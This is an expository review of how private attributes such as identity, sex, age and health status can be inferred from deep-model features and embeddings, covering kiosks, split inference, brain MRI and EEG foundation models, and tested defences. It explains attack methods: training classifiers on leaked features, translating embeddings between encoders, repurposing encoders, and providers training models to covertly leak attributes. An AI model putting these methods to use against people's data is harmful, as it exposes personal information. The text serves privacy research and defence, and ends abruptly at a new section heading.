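# Inferring private attributes from the features of deep models, and limiting the leakage by perturbing or removing features

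## What is attribute inference from features, and who could carry it out?

Attribute inference from features is the prediction of a private fact about a person, such as identity, sex, age or a health condition, from numbers that a machine-learning system computed for another purpose. Whoever makes the prediction does not need the original photograph, recording or scan. The people at risk are those whose data a trained model processes in everyday use. A larger body of work studies what can be learned from models about their training data.

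Operators of advertising screens and wayfinding kiosks, for example, use neural networks to gauge how passers-by react. *Training Privacy-Preserving Video Analytics Pipelines by Suppressing Features* (Li and Cavallaro, 2022) studies what private information such a network leaks. Software finds the face in the camera's picture and passes it to the network, a chain of layers that each turn the numbers they receive into new ones. The longest part of the network is ResNet-18, a standard image network that outputs 512 values at each position in a 7-by-7 grid, or 25,088 numbers in all. A second module rearranges and refines these numbers. A last layer then produces seven scores, for surprise, fear, disgust, happiness, sadness, anger and a neutral expression, and the kiosk reports the emotion with the highest score.

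The picture is the raw input, and the emotion is the task label, which the pipeline is built to predict. The numbers in between are features. The encoder is the part of the model that turns raw input into features, and the classifier is the part that turns features into a label. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) writes the whole model as M = C ∘ E, where the encoder E maps an input x to features z = E(x), and the classifier C maps z to a probability for each task label y. Any layer's output can serve as z, so the engineer or the attacker can choose where the encoder ends and the classifier begins. An embedding is a fixed-length list of features that a network computes and people reuse for other tasks.

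A private attribute, written s, is a fact about the person that the pipeline should not reveal. The kiosk's task does not include predicting gender or age group, yet Li and Cavallaro could train a second classifier to guess both from the features well above chance.

### Where someone else can see the features

Malware can reach the features inside the kiosk itself. Li and Cavallaro assume that the device has a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that other software cannot read. Such areas are small, and theirs has room for only the last few layers, perhaps just the final one, so the outputs of ResNet-18 and of the second module sit in ordinary memory where malware can copy them. The scenario also depends on the kiosk keeping the picture itself safe. An attacker who could read the picture would have little use for the features, because a classifier can guess gender and age better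 from the original image.

Many devices send features to a server for the rest of the computation, so more people could gain access to them. In *Privacy Partitioning*, Chi, Owusu and colleagues (2018) consider an eavesdropper on the traffic between device and server, an intruder or malware on the server, and the server's administrator, who may want to learn more about users than the service requires.

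Hospitals and research groups deliberately share features. A large general-purpose network (a foundation model) can turn each medical image into an embedding, which is smaller than the image and takes less compute to train on, and partners in a study can exchange embeddings instead of scans. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a hospital that releases embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can build detectors for a collapsed lung. The private attribute is whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past invasive treatment. The attacker could well be another hospital in the same study rather than a hacker. Brain scans raise the same concern. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) reports that an ordinary classifier could predict subjects' sex from the embeddings of encoders that had not been trained for that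 purpose.

Stored features are exposed for as long as someone keeps them. Search software now commonly uses vector databases, which store embeddings and retrieve the records whose embeddings are closest to a query. *More Than You Expect!* (2026) points out that anyone who can read those embeddings unencrypted may be able to reconstruct the text behind them. Encryption is only a partial defense, because the server can still see which records each query returns. A kiosk operator who logs features for later analysis creates a similar store. Features can also leak from such stores without a sophisticated attack. *Privacy in Deep Learning* (Mireshghallah, Taram et al., 2020) cites an Intel Security study that attributed 43% of data leakage to employees, about half of it unintentional.

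### Split inference and its privacy promise

In split inference, also called model partitioning, a device runs the first layers of a network and sends the resulting features to a server, which runs the rest. Engineers split models this way so that small devices could use large models. Around 2017 and 2018, several groups argued that it would also protect privacy, since the raw input never leaves the device.

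Osia, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Inference for Rich User Data on The Cloud*, wanted phone users to get a gender or emotion prediction from a photograph without letting the cloud operator recognise the face. Running everything on the phone was unattractive, partly because phones struggled with large networks and companies did not want to give users their full models. Their privacy argument was that later layers grow more specific to the task, so information the task does not need should gradually drop out. Earlier experiments had also found that images reconstructed from later layers were less accurate.

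Osia and colleagues did not rely on this effect alone, because they noted that deep networks also learn general features that serve many tasks, which works against privacy. They retrained the network, reduced the number of values it sent, and added random noise to the rest. Chi and colleagues considered splitting the network without further protection insufficient, because an attacker can often estimate the raw input fairly accurately from what the local layers send out.

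Later work supports that warning. Lei, Chen and Chen (2025), in *DRAG*, reconstructed high-quality images from the deep layers of a vision foundation model, where little of the picture would have survived according to the older reasoning. Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, write that people still often assume an image is protected because it stays on the device. Their method recovers images from the features of five networks. It needs pairs of images and features for training, but no knowledge of the network's internals.

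The same arrangement is now used for text with language models. *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes what a cloud provider receives under different ways of serving a model. With ordinary cloud service, the provider receives the user's prompt. With a plain split, it receives the model's hidden states (its internal features) and a trace of the tokens, the word fragments that the model processes, and the user gets no formal guarantee. The paper's own, more careful scheme still gives the provider readable features, because the server needs them to finish the computation. Cryptography can avoid this. In *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration* (2026), the servers work on encrypted data and never receive the key. The usual objection is the overhead, and in 2018 Chi and colleagues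 thought such protocols too heavy for low-powered devices.

### What the attacker has, and what the attacker lacks

The standard attacker in this literature is "honest but curious": someone, such as a server operator, who runs the agreed computation correctly and then tries to learn more from the data it produces. In Song and Shmatikov's version, the attacker has the target person's features z* but not their raw input x*. The attacker also has an auxiliary set of other people's inputs for which the private attribute is known, and can run the encoder on inputs they choose, without necessarily knowing its internal workings.

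The attack is ordinary supervised learning. The attacker runs the encoder on every input x in the auxiliary set, pairs each output E(x) with the known attribute s, and trains a classifier on these pairs. The classifier then predicts the target's attribute from z*. For the kiosk, the attacker would run the emotion network on a few thousand photographs of people whose ages are known, train an age classifier on the resulting features, and apply it to the features of passers-by. The auxiliary photographs need not come from the same collection as the target's. Song and Shmatikov, however, gave their attacker a fairly generous auxiliary set, half the size of the model's own training data.

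Attackers can often get access to the encoder easily. Many foundation models are public, and *Transform Before You Query* (2025) assumes that a company running a vector database can use the embedding model on its server to produce as many pairs of text and embedding as it likes. Labelled examples take more effort to get, but some attackers already have them. In the chest X-ray case, a participating hospital can check its own patients' records for chest tubes and train on their released embeddings. It does not need the encoder. It also does not need to know how the first hospital protected the embeddings, because its training examples have already gone through the same protection.

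Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed both requirements for text. Their attacker has a dump of embeddings from an unknown encoder, a different encoder that anyone can run, and a rough idea of the material, such as that it is English text. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate the unknown embeddings into the space of the known encoder without any matched pairs. The attacker then embeds the names of candidate attributes, such as diseases, and checks which lie closest to each translated record. On a sample of 8,192 patient records, the translated embedding lay closest to the correct record every time for some pairs of encoders, but only about 1% of the time for the worst pair. Their standard training runs used a million text passages for each encoder, so a small leak may be harder to exploit.

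A service provider can also act dishonestly by training its model to leak a private attribute. Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz, in *Honest-but-Curious Nets* (2021), trained classifiers to do their stated task while hiding a private attribute in their outputs. In one comparison, accuracy on the stated task stayed at about 81%, while accuracy on the private attribute rose from 58% with a normal classifier to 83%. A user who checked only whether the service worked would not notice the leak, and keeping the inner layers on the device would not prevent it, because the final scores contain the private information.

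### Other attacks with similar names

In membership inference, the attacker wants to know whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, give the example of a model trained on the records of patients with an infectious disease, where learning that someone's record was in the set reveals that they were infected. The attack on the features works even on people who were never in the training set, as the passer-by at the kiosk probably wasn't.

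Reconstruction, or feature inversion, tries to recover the whole input. If it succeeds, it can also expose private attributes, since they may be visible in a recovered face. Attribute inference can succeed even when reconstruction fails, because features may support a good guess at someone's age without containing enough information to redraw the face. Even a convincing reconstruction may include details that were not in the original, because many different images can produce the same features, and Perera and colleagues' method generates plausible detail where the features do not determine it.

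Attribute inference from features is most easily confused with an older attack of the same name. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) attacked a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, from a patient's genes and background. Their attacker knows the model, the patient's actual stable dose and some demographic details, and wants to infer a genetic marker. The attacker runs every possible record that fits the known details through the model, then weights each record by how common its values are in the population and how well the predicted dose matches the real one. The attacker then guesses the marker value with the most total weight. This guess was correct up to 22 percentage points more often than one based on population rates alone.

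Later work found this older attack much weaker than it had seemed. In *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) tested it on classifiers and found a negligible advantage, even where membership inference succeeded. An attacker could still get close to the true values, however. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) compared such attacks with imputation, which fills in the missing field from known statistics without using the model. Attackers who could only query the model rarely learned more than imputation revealed. Those who could inspect its internals sometimes did, especially when they knew little about the population. When these attackers had only 50 records of their own to learn from, about half of the 100 Texas hospital records they ranked most likely to belong to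 Hispanic patients did, compared with about a quarter for imputation.

None of this shows that features are safe, because the two attackers start with different information. The older attacker has an incomplete record and tries to infer the missing field from a model. The attacker at the kiosk has numbers that an encoder computed from a complete picture of the person, in which the private attribute was visible. In official documents, "attribute inference" may mean the older attack on training records, as it does in the taxonomy of the US standards institute, NIST (2025).

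### Four families of defence

In 2020, Mireshghallah and colleagues found a large literature on protecting training data but only a handful of methods for protecting the data users send to a deployed model. The methods developed since then fall into four families.

- **Perturbing or removing features.** The defender adds noise to the features, replaces some of them with constants, or drops them before anyone else receives the rest.
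- **Retraining the encoder.** The defender trains the network to do its task while making a named private attribute hard to predict from its features, usually by pitting it against a classifier that stands in for the attacker.
- **Erasing afterwards.** The defender leaves the encoder alone and applies a fixed transformation to finished embeddings, as in LEACE, which He and colleagues describe as making the average embedding identical for people with and without the attribute, on the data used to fit it.
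- **Adding calibrated noise with a proof.** The defender scales the noise to the most that one person's record can change the output, which yields a mathematical limit on how much the released result can depend on that record, the guarantee that Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, set out under the name of differential privacy.

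## Why do features learned for one task reveal other things about a person?

The features of a network trained to predict one label usually contain much more information than that label. The network cannot add facts about a person that were missing from the photograph or recording, but it often keeps facts that its task does not require. Researchers have proposed several reasons for this, and which one applies matters to a defender because information the task depends on is harder to remove than information that happens to remain.

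### How little the attack needs

As in the kiosk example, the attacker trains a classifier, the attack model, on the features of people whose private attribute they already know, and then applies it to the target's features. The attacker does not alter the encoder or use the task label. Song and Shmatikov used a small network with two hidden layers as the attack model, but a simpler model can be enough. In *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?*, Chhaglani (2026) fitted logistic regression, which only computes weighted sums of the features, to embeddings from four public sound-recognition encoders. Trained on one two-second clip per speaker, it picked the right speaker out of five between 43% and 72% of the time, depending on the encoder, against 20% by chance. A test with five speakers is very small, but it shows that the attack does not always need a large labelled collection.

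### The overlearning experiments

In a study that appeared in 2019 and at a conference in 2020, Song and Shmatikov named the effect that makes this attack work "overlearning". They trained networks on 80% of each of seven data sets, six of which concern people, and then attacked the features of the remaining 20%. The features came from the last hidden layer, just before the output, where you would expect the least information irrelevant to the task. The table compares the attack with always guessing the most common value.

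| Data | Task label | Private attribute | Guessing | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | Charlson index (a mortality estimate) above zero | Age, in nine bands | 16.00% | 32.52% |
| UTKFace photographs | Gender | Race | 42.52% | 62.18% |
| FaceScrub photographs | Gender | Identity, among 500 people | 1.42% | 33.65% |
| Tweets | Author's age | Author, among 151 | 6.93% | 38.46% |
| Yelp reviews | Review score | Author, among 137 | 15.88% | 33.09% |
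| Photo albums | Identity | Whether two people were in the same photo | 68.50% | 87.95% |

On FaceScrub, a network classified gender correctly 98.77% of the time. The 64 numbers in its last hidden layer were also enough to identify the right person out of 500 in a third of the photographs.

Song and Shmatikov argue that the task labels could not have revealed these attributes, because the two were almost uncorrelated in the data. They report Cramér's V, a measure of association between two categories that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It was 0.149 for the Charlson index and age, 0.035 for gender and race, and 0.044 for gender and identity. The last figure cannot be right, because each person in FaceScrub has one gender label, so identity determines gender completely and V should be 1. The printed value is very close to √(1/499), which results from dividing by the number of people minus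 one instead of the number of genders minus one. If the other figures contain the same error, the association between gender and race is still weak, at about 0.07 or less, but the one between the Charlson index and age is about 0.42.

The error only slightly weakens the results on faces. A label with two values can at most double the accuracy of the best blind guess, so knowing someone's gender would raise the chance of identifying them from 1.42% to no more than 2.84%. The health result is less secure because doubling 16% gives 32%, almost exactly the accuracy the attack achieved. The Charlson label is unlikely to double the accuracy by itself, but it could account for a good part of the leakage.

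Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, had already avoided this problem by balancing their data. They trained small text networks to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, or whether it mentioned another user. They chose the tweets so that each private attribute was equally common under both task labels, and a blind guess would be right half the time. Their attack predicted race correctly in 64.5% of cases from the sentiment network's features and in 71.5% from the mention network's. From mention networks, it also predicted gender with 60.1% accuracy and age group with 59.4%. Networks trained directly on gender and age reached only 67.7% and 64.8%, so the mention features kept more than half of that advantage over guessing. The race labels were estimated from location and wording, so the race attack may have picked up dialect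 as much as race.

Given this earlier work, Song and Shmatikov exaggerated when they wrote that, apart from one anecdotal mention, the research literature had never described the phenomenon. Their contribution was to show it across several kinds of data and to ask what causes it.

### General features in the early layers

One reason, according to Song and Shmatikov, is that very different tasks need the same early processing. A network has to pick out edges and shapes in a face whether it is predicting gender or race. They trained one network to predict gender and another to predict the private attribute, then compared the two layer by layer using centred kernel alignment. This measure is high when inputs that produce similar outputs in one layer also produce similar outputs in the other. The early layers of the two networks were very similar, and became so early in training.

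Shared early layers alone do not explain leakage from the last hidden layer. In the UTKFace comparison, where the private attribute was race, the networks were similar mostly in their early layers. On FaceScrub, the later layers of the gender and identity networks were also similar, which fits the high rate of identification there.

Another experiment more strongly supports the idea that the features are general. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, so the training data had no racial variation. They then tried to infer race from the features these classifiers produced for faces of four races. The attack's accuracy was 61.95% after training on White faces only, 61.99% on Black faces, 60.85% on Asian faces and 60.81% on Indian faces, almost the same as the 62.18% for the network trained on everyone. Only the attacker's examples had to include more than one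 race. A defender therefore cannot stop features from revealing an attribute by excluding variation in that attribute from the training data.

Song and Shmatikov also conjecture that varied training data produces more general features. They trained two gender classifiers on the same number of photographs, one using photographs of 50 people and the other photographs of 500. The features of the 50-person network stayed closer to what they were before training, which suggests that it learned a simpler solution. This evidence is indirect, since they did not report whether the 50-person network leaked less.

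Leakage falls with depth, as expected if early layers are general and later ones specific. In 2017 Osia and colleagues froze the first part of a 16-layer gender classifier and trained the rest to recognise 100 celebrities. The more layers they froze, the less accurate recognition became. But using a late layer doesn't reliably protect identity. In *Deep Private-Feature Extraction*, Osia, Taheri and colleagues (2018) reconstructed faces from a late layer of a network that predicts facial attributes, and the people were still easy to recognise.

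### Attributes that help with the task

A private attribute can also persist in the features because the network uses it for its task. If most of the positive tweets in a training set come from one group of people, signs of membership in that group help predict sentiment. Elazar and Goldberg tested this by unbalancing their data so that, for example, 80% of the tweets under one task label came from men and 80% under the other came from women. They kept the attacker's data balanced, so the attacker couldn't infer the attribute from the predicted task label. Leakage of race from the sentiment network rose from 64.5% to 73.5%, and leakage of gender from the mention network rose from 60.1% to 64.0%. Leakage of age barely changed, from 59.4% to 59.7%.

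A private attribute's correlation with the task does not always make it easier to read from the features. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used artificial images in which they could set exactly how often properties such as shape and colour occurred together. After they trained a network to name the shape, a correlated colour was generally no easier to read from the features than before training, and often harder. The correlated property became slightly easier to read only when the two matched about 90% of the time. When two properties predicted the label equally well, the network came to represent one of them far more clearly than the other. A private attribute that correlates with the task may therefore leak less than expected if the network can use an easier cue.

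Conversely, an attribute may be useful without being correlated with the label. *Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks* (2021) examined networks that process an image in several passes and name the object in it. The object's position, size and orientation were independent of its category, yet the features carried more information about all three with each pass. Knowing where an object is and which way it faces presumably makes it easier to identify.

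Features learned for more detailed tasks can also reveal more about who a person is. Osia, Taheri and colleagues started with a network that predicted only gender, then added age, smiling, big lips and big nose to its task. Each addition made identity harder to hide at a given level of accuracy. A sufficiently detailed description of a face begins to identify the person, and no defence can remove that part of the leakage while keeping the description accurate.

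### Information that training leaves in place

Much of the leakage may occur simply because ordinary training does not penalise it. The usual training loss, −log p(y|z), depends only on the probability the classifier gives to the correct task label. If two encoders support equally good gender predictions, but the features of one also reveal who the person is, the loss is the same for both and does not push training towards the more private encoder. The features also have ample room for extra information. A two-valued gender label takes one bit and identifying one of 500 people takes about nine, while the 64 numbers in Song and Shmatikov's last hidden layer can hold far more.

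Hermann and Lampinen examined the features of networks before and after training. One set of their images showed a large letter built from small copies of another letter. A simple classifier could identify either letter from a late layer of an untrained network with random weights more than 60% of the time, against 4.3% by chance. Training the network to name one of the letters made that letter easier to identify and the other harder, though the classifier still identified the other more often than chance. In these experiments, the trained features leaked irrelevant information because it was there before training and training removed only some of it.

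This casts doubt on the word "overlearning", which suggests that the network learns to recognise race or identity during training. Song and Shmatikov did not report an attack on an untrained encoder, so their results don't show how much of this ability came from training. The contribution of training probably differs between attributes. In a further test with strings of zeros and ones, Hermann and Lampinen found that individual input values could be read with around 80% accuracy even when they were irrelevant to the task, but a property that depended on a complicated combination of values could be read only when the network used it. By that reasoning, skin tone might be readable from almost any image encoder, while identity, which depends on many details together, would be readable only from features shaped by training.

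Some research suggests that longer training may reduce what features reveal beyond the task label. When engineers keep training a classifier after it makes no more errors on its training data, the last-layer features of examples with the same label can contract towards a single point, an effect known as neural collapse. Features that had collapsed completely would reveal only the task label. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) describes how this compression may leave less information in the features that is useful for other tasks, which makes them harder to reuse but would help protect privacy.

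In practice the collapse is usually incomplete. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) took a standard set of images in ten classes and merged the classes in pairs, so that airplanes and dogs, for instance, shared one label. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until its features had contracted into five clusters. Each cluster still contained two smaller ones, corresponding to the original classes, even after 1,000 passes through the training data. Without using the original labels, they separated these smaller clusters and built a classifier that recognised the ten classes in new images with 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten. They also proved, for a simple network with one hidden layer and idealised data, that groups sharing a label stay separate in the features.

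The 500 people in FaceScrub are similarly grouped under two labels, with many individuals in each. The comparison is imperfect because Yang and colleagues found weaker separation when the merged classes resembled each other, as bicycles and motorcycles do, and two women's faces are more alike than an airplane and a dog. They also did not find the effect in every type of network. Still, *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) reports that ordinary training leaves considerable variation among examples with the same label, so engineers should not expect neural collapse to protect privacy by default.

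If surplus information remains because nothing penalises it, adding a penalty should remove it. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) tested this in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, using two sets of images built from known factors. Ordinary classifiers identified an object's shape with 100% accuracy, but their features also removed 11.3% of the uncertainty about an irrelevant factor in one set and 42.7% in the other. Penalising information about anything outside a chosen list of properties reduced both figures to zero. A light penalty left task accuracy at 100% in one set but lowered it by about seven percentage points in the other. Heavier penalties severely reduced accuracy in both, because the researchers had deliberately left factors that the task needed off the list.

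In at least one case, then, the irrelevant information could be removed without reducing task accuracy. Photographs of people are more complex than these images, and when Song and Shmatikov trained their own networks to hide private attributes, the networks often lost task accuracy or still leaked substantial information.

### Turning the encoder into a detector

Someone who has the trained model can do more than attack individual features. They can keep the model's early layers, attach a new classifier, and continue training the whole model on a small set of examples labelled with the private attribute, which Song and Shmatikov call repurposing. The new model takes a photograph and outputs the private attribute, such as the person's identity. This attack requires photographs of the targets, whereas the inference attack requires only their features.

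Song and Shmatikov repurposed their networks using 2% to 10% as many examples as the original training set, and compared each with a network trained from scratch on the same examples. Repurposing the gender classifier to recognise people in FaceScrub raised accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points. Repurposing the age classifier to identify authors of tweets raised it by 7 to 13 points, with the largest gain when labelled data was scarcest. For race, the gain was 0.25 to 4.7 points. The health model did slightly worse at three of the five data sizes, according to their figures, although they write that repurposed models always did better.

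The comparison with training from scratch somewhat overstates the benefit of repurposing, because a real attacker with few labelled photographs would probably start from a public image encoder. Song and Shmatikov did not test whether the gender classifier offers any advantage over such an encoder, but their results do show that its early layers contain information useful for identification. Deleting the original training data would not prevent repurposing, because the attacker uses the trained layers and a new set of examples.

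### Small networks and closed lists of people

The best-known results in this area come from small networks and low-resolution images. Song and Shmatikov's face networks had three convolutional layers (which scan an image for local patterns) followed by two fully connected layers, and their photographs measured 50 by 50 pixels. Larger networks and sharper images could leak more, because there is more detail to pass on, or less, if greater depth compresses the features further. Results from small networks don't show which effect is stronger.

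Identifying someone among 500 known people is also easier than identifying someone in a crowd. The attack model chose from a fixed list, had labelled photographs of everyone on it, and was never tested on strangers. The gender classifier had almost certainly trained on other photographs of the same 500 people. The 33.65% figure therefore applies to something like a company checking which of its employees walked past a sensor, and does not estimate how often a kiosk's features would identify a random passer-by.

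Closed groups can distort results for other attributes too. In Chhaglani's test, a classifier predicted gender from one audio encoder's features with 100% accuracy, but clips from the same five speakers could appear in both the training and the test data. A classifier that had only learned to recognize the five voices would have scored just as well. Tests are more informative when each person's data is in either the training set or the test set, but not both. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* separated people this way when predicting sex from brain scans.

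## What do features in current use reveal about identity and health?

In studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers predicted people's sex from features of brain scans and smartwatch data, and matched scans and brain-wave recordings to the people they came from. Far fewer studies have tried to infer undisclosed illnesses.

### Recognising a person or reading an attribute

The meaning of such a result depends on whether the same people appear in the training and test data, as they could in Chhaglani's test with five speakers. If one woman has brain scans in both sets and their embeddings lie close together, the attack model can learn to label that region "female" and classify her test scans correctly without learning anything that applies to other women. The attacker gains nothing from this, because they already had to know her sex to train the model.

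When all of a person's scans go into the same set, the attack model has to rely on something that people of the same sex share. If it predicts sex well, the features encode sex itself or something correlated with it in the data, such as a scanner that one hospital used mainly for men.

Removing duplicate files doesn't solve the problem. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* reports that a classifier of rare neurological diseases made no errors on its test images. The researchers had removed identical files but had no patient identifiers, so neighbouring slices of one person's brain could have ended up in both the training and test sets.

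Nebbia, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Re-identification of patients from imaging features extracted by foundation models*, give a rough idea of how much recognising a patient might help to predict an attribute. They predicted patients' sex from features of retinal photographs. The AUC was 0.821 for photographs that they could also match to the right patient and 0.768 for the others. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random person with the attribute than to a random person without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Sex could therefore be predicted better than by guessing even when the patient could not be recognised. Sharper photographs might make both tasks easier, so recognition may not explain the whole difference.

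### Brain scans

*Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* tested five public encoders, none of them trained to recognise people, on two collections of scans that were not in their training data. OASIS-2 has 150 people with two to five scans each, taken at least a year apart. MIRIAD has 69 people with up to twelve scans each, taken over about two years.

To test re-identification, the researchers matched each scan to the one with the most similar embedding in the rest of the collection. A match was correct if both scans came from the same person. To predict sex, they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on people outside the test set. The table gives balanced accuracy for sex, the average of the accuracy for women and for men.

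| Encoder | Trained on | Re-identified, OASIS-2 | Re-identified, MIRIAD | Sex, OASIS-2 | Sex, MIRIAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | Brain scans | 92.1% | 99.4% | 67.7% | 69.5% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | Brain scans | 66.5% | 97.1% | 70.1% | 77.9% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | Brain scans | 57.6% | 97.3% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| DINO-ViT | Ordinary photographs | 82.4% | 97.5% | 78.9% | 87.2% |
| SAM-Med3D | Medical scans of many organs | 13.9% | 77.5% | 86.3% | 88.5% |
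| Guessing | | 0.7% | 1.4% | 50% | 50% |

The paper's text puts re-identification for SAM-Med3D on MIRIAD at 89%, but two of its tables agree on 77.5%.

An encoder that makes people hard to identify can still reveal their sex. SAM-Med3D had the lowest re-identification rates but the second-highest accuracy for sex, while AnatCL had the highest re-identification rates and the lowest accuracy for sex. This may be because the software for AnatCL and 3D-Neuro-SimCLR first aligns every brain to a common template, which can remove differences in size, and men's brains are larger on average. The study did not test this explanation.

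The re-identification figures apply to an attacker who already has another scan of the target. Every scan also had a correct match in the collection, whereas a real attacker would have to work out when the target was absent. MIRIAD was easier partly because it has fewer people and more scans of each. With only two to five scans kept per person, the rate for SAM-Med3D fell to 59%, but the rates for the other four encoders stayed above 91%.

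Features computed without deep networks can also identify people this well. Fifteen anatomical measurements from standard brain-imaging software matched 75.0% of scans in OASIS-2 and 99.9% in MIRIAD. Much of the risk comes from the brain's anatomy, which differs between people and changes slowly, so any detailed description of a person's brain is likely to identify them.

### Brain waves

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. In *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, Tai (2026) audited the embeddings of three EEG foundation models: BIOT, LaBraM and EEGPT. Most of the tests concern "spectral attributes", which describe how the power in a recording is spread across slow and fast frequencies. Deep sleep, for example, produces strong slow waves. Spectral attributes carry some information about a person's state and can help to tell people apart, though they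 are not personal facts in the way that sex or a diagnosis is.

Tai computed the spectral attributes A from the raw recording and trained a decoder g to predict them from the embedding E. The leakage score is

L = corr(A, g(E)) − max corr(A, g(C)),

where C stands for control embeddings, either random numbers or real embeddings shuffled so that they no longer belong to the right recordings. A score of zero means that the decoder did no better with the real embeddings than with the best of these controls.

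When the same 20 people appeared in training and test data, a large decoder scored 0.753 on BIOT, 0.487 on LaBraM and 0.547 on EEGPT. When Tai trained it on 13 people and tested it on the other seven, the scores fell to 0.399, 0.284 and 0.387. Part of the original result therefore depended on testing with people from the training data, or with recordings from the same session, but much of it carried over to new people. Scores for new people also stayed above zero on three other data sets, although none had more than 23 people.

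Tai trained logistic regression on LaBraM embeddings of sleep recordings from eight people, then used it to predict which of five sleep stages five other people were in. Its balanced accuracy was 51%, against 20% for guessing. An attacker could also identify people from embeddings, but only people whose recordings the attacker already had. With 20 such people to choose from, a simple comparison picked the right one 95% of the time for BIOT, 76% for LaBraM and 47% for EEGPT.

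### A decoder that works on another encoder

Tai also tested whether a decoder trained on one encoder would work on another. The attacker first trains a decoder on embeddings from encoder S, then fits a linear map that converts embeddings from encoder T into those of S. To read a new embedding from T, the attacker applies the map and then the decoder. Across all six pairings of the three encoders, the method scored between 0.244 and 0.435 on people who were in neither training set, and every 95% confidence interval was above zero.

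The result suggests that encoders with different designs and training data store spectral information in similar ways. The bridge is of limited use to an attacker, because fitting it requires embeddings of the same recordings from both encoders. Someone who has those embeddings and knows the attributes of the recordings could train a decoder on T directly. The vec2vec method for text is a more practical threat in this respect, because it needs no matched pairs.

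Tai proves that if the two encoders share enough of the attribute information, the transferred decoder must achieve at least a certain score. Tai then uses the measured scores to infer a minimum amount of sharing. This inference is invalid, because if more sharing guarantees a higher score, a measured score gives a maximum amount of sharing, not a minimum. The measurements do not depend on this inference.

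### Why other privacy tests miss the leak

Testing embeddings for membership inference or reconstruction does not show that they are safe to release, because neither test measures attribute leakage. Attribute leakage also affects people outside the training data, and it can occur even when reconstruction fails. For example, an attacker can recover a recording's power spectrum without being able to reconstruct the recording, because the spectrum leaves out the timing of the waves.

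In Tai's audit, membership attacks on small classifiers trained on the embeddings had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.70, so some of them found a moderate leak. The audit includes no real reconstruction attack. Its check for copied signals found no nearly identical neighbouring stretches of raw recording. This rules out one trivial explanation for the leakage but does not show that reconstruction would fail.

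*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) gives better evidence that the two risks are separate. Askari and Golnari trained classifiers on chest X-ray embeddings from three foundation models and measured how clearly each patient's sex, race and age showed in the embedding. How clearly they showed barely predicted how easily a membership attack could detect that the patient was in the training data. Removing the demographic information that a linear classifier could read also left membership leakage unchanged. Leakage depended instead on the size of the classifier and how long it trained. With one encoder, the membership attack had an AUC of 0.694 against a linear classifier and 0.907 against a larger network that was no better at diagnosis.

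### Defences tested on brain-wave embeddings

Adding random noise to the embeddings protected identity better than spectral attributes. At the highest noise level Tai tested, the rate of picking the right person from BIOT embeddings fell from 92% to 26%, while the leakage score for spectral attributes fell from 0.841 to 0.345. The drop in attribute leakage is still large, although Tai's summary describes standard defences as leaving it essentially unchanged.

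Tai explains the difference with a simplified model in which many features carry the same attribute. A decoder can average over these features, which cancels much of the independent noise. The correlation between the true and decoded attributes is then 1/√(1 + σ²/α), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and α measures how strongly the features carry the attribute. When σ² equals α, the correlation is still 0.71. Choosing between 20 similar people requires more precision, so less noise is enough to disrupt it.

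An attacker who knows the noise level can do slightly better by giving less weight to features whose signal is obscured by noise. Without noise, an attacker could tell sleep from waking with 90.7% balanced accuracy in people outside the training data. At the highest noise level, accuracy fell to 79.9% for an attacker who did not adjust for the noise and 81.7% for one who did.

Compressing the embeddings was less effective at hiding identity. An attacker still picked the right person 77% of the time after Tai reduced them to 16 numbers, and 67% of the time after the most severe random deletion of features. Spectral attributes could still be inferred in both cases. Nothing makes a narrow bottleneck discard private information in particular, and 16 numbers are enough to separate 20 people.

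Tai also tried differentially private training, in which a smaller value of the parameter ε means a stricter privacy limit. Tai applied it to the downstream head, the small classifier that predicts the task label from the embeddings, with these results for telling sleep from waking:

| ε | Balanced accuracy on the task | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.912 | 0.401 |
| 8 | 0.911 | 0.399 |
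| 4 | 0.909 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.642 | 0.119 |

The task label and the private attribute were the same in this experiment, so any useful classifier counted as leaky, and the defence could hardly have appeared to work without destroying the task. Training the head differently also leaves the embeddings unchanged, so an attacker who has them can train another classifier. Differential privacy applied in this way protects the people whose data trained the head, which is a different goal from stopping someone inferring private attributes from the embeddings.

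### Race and identity in chest X-rays

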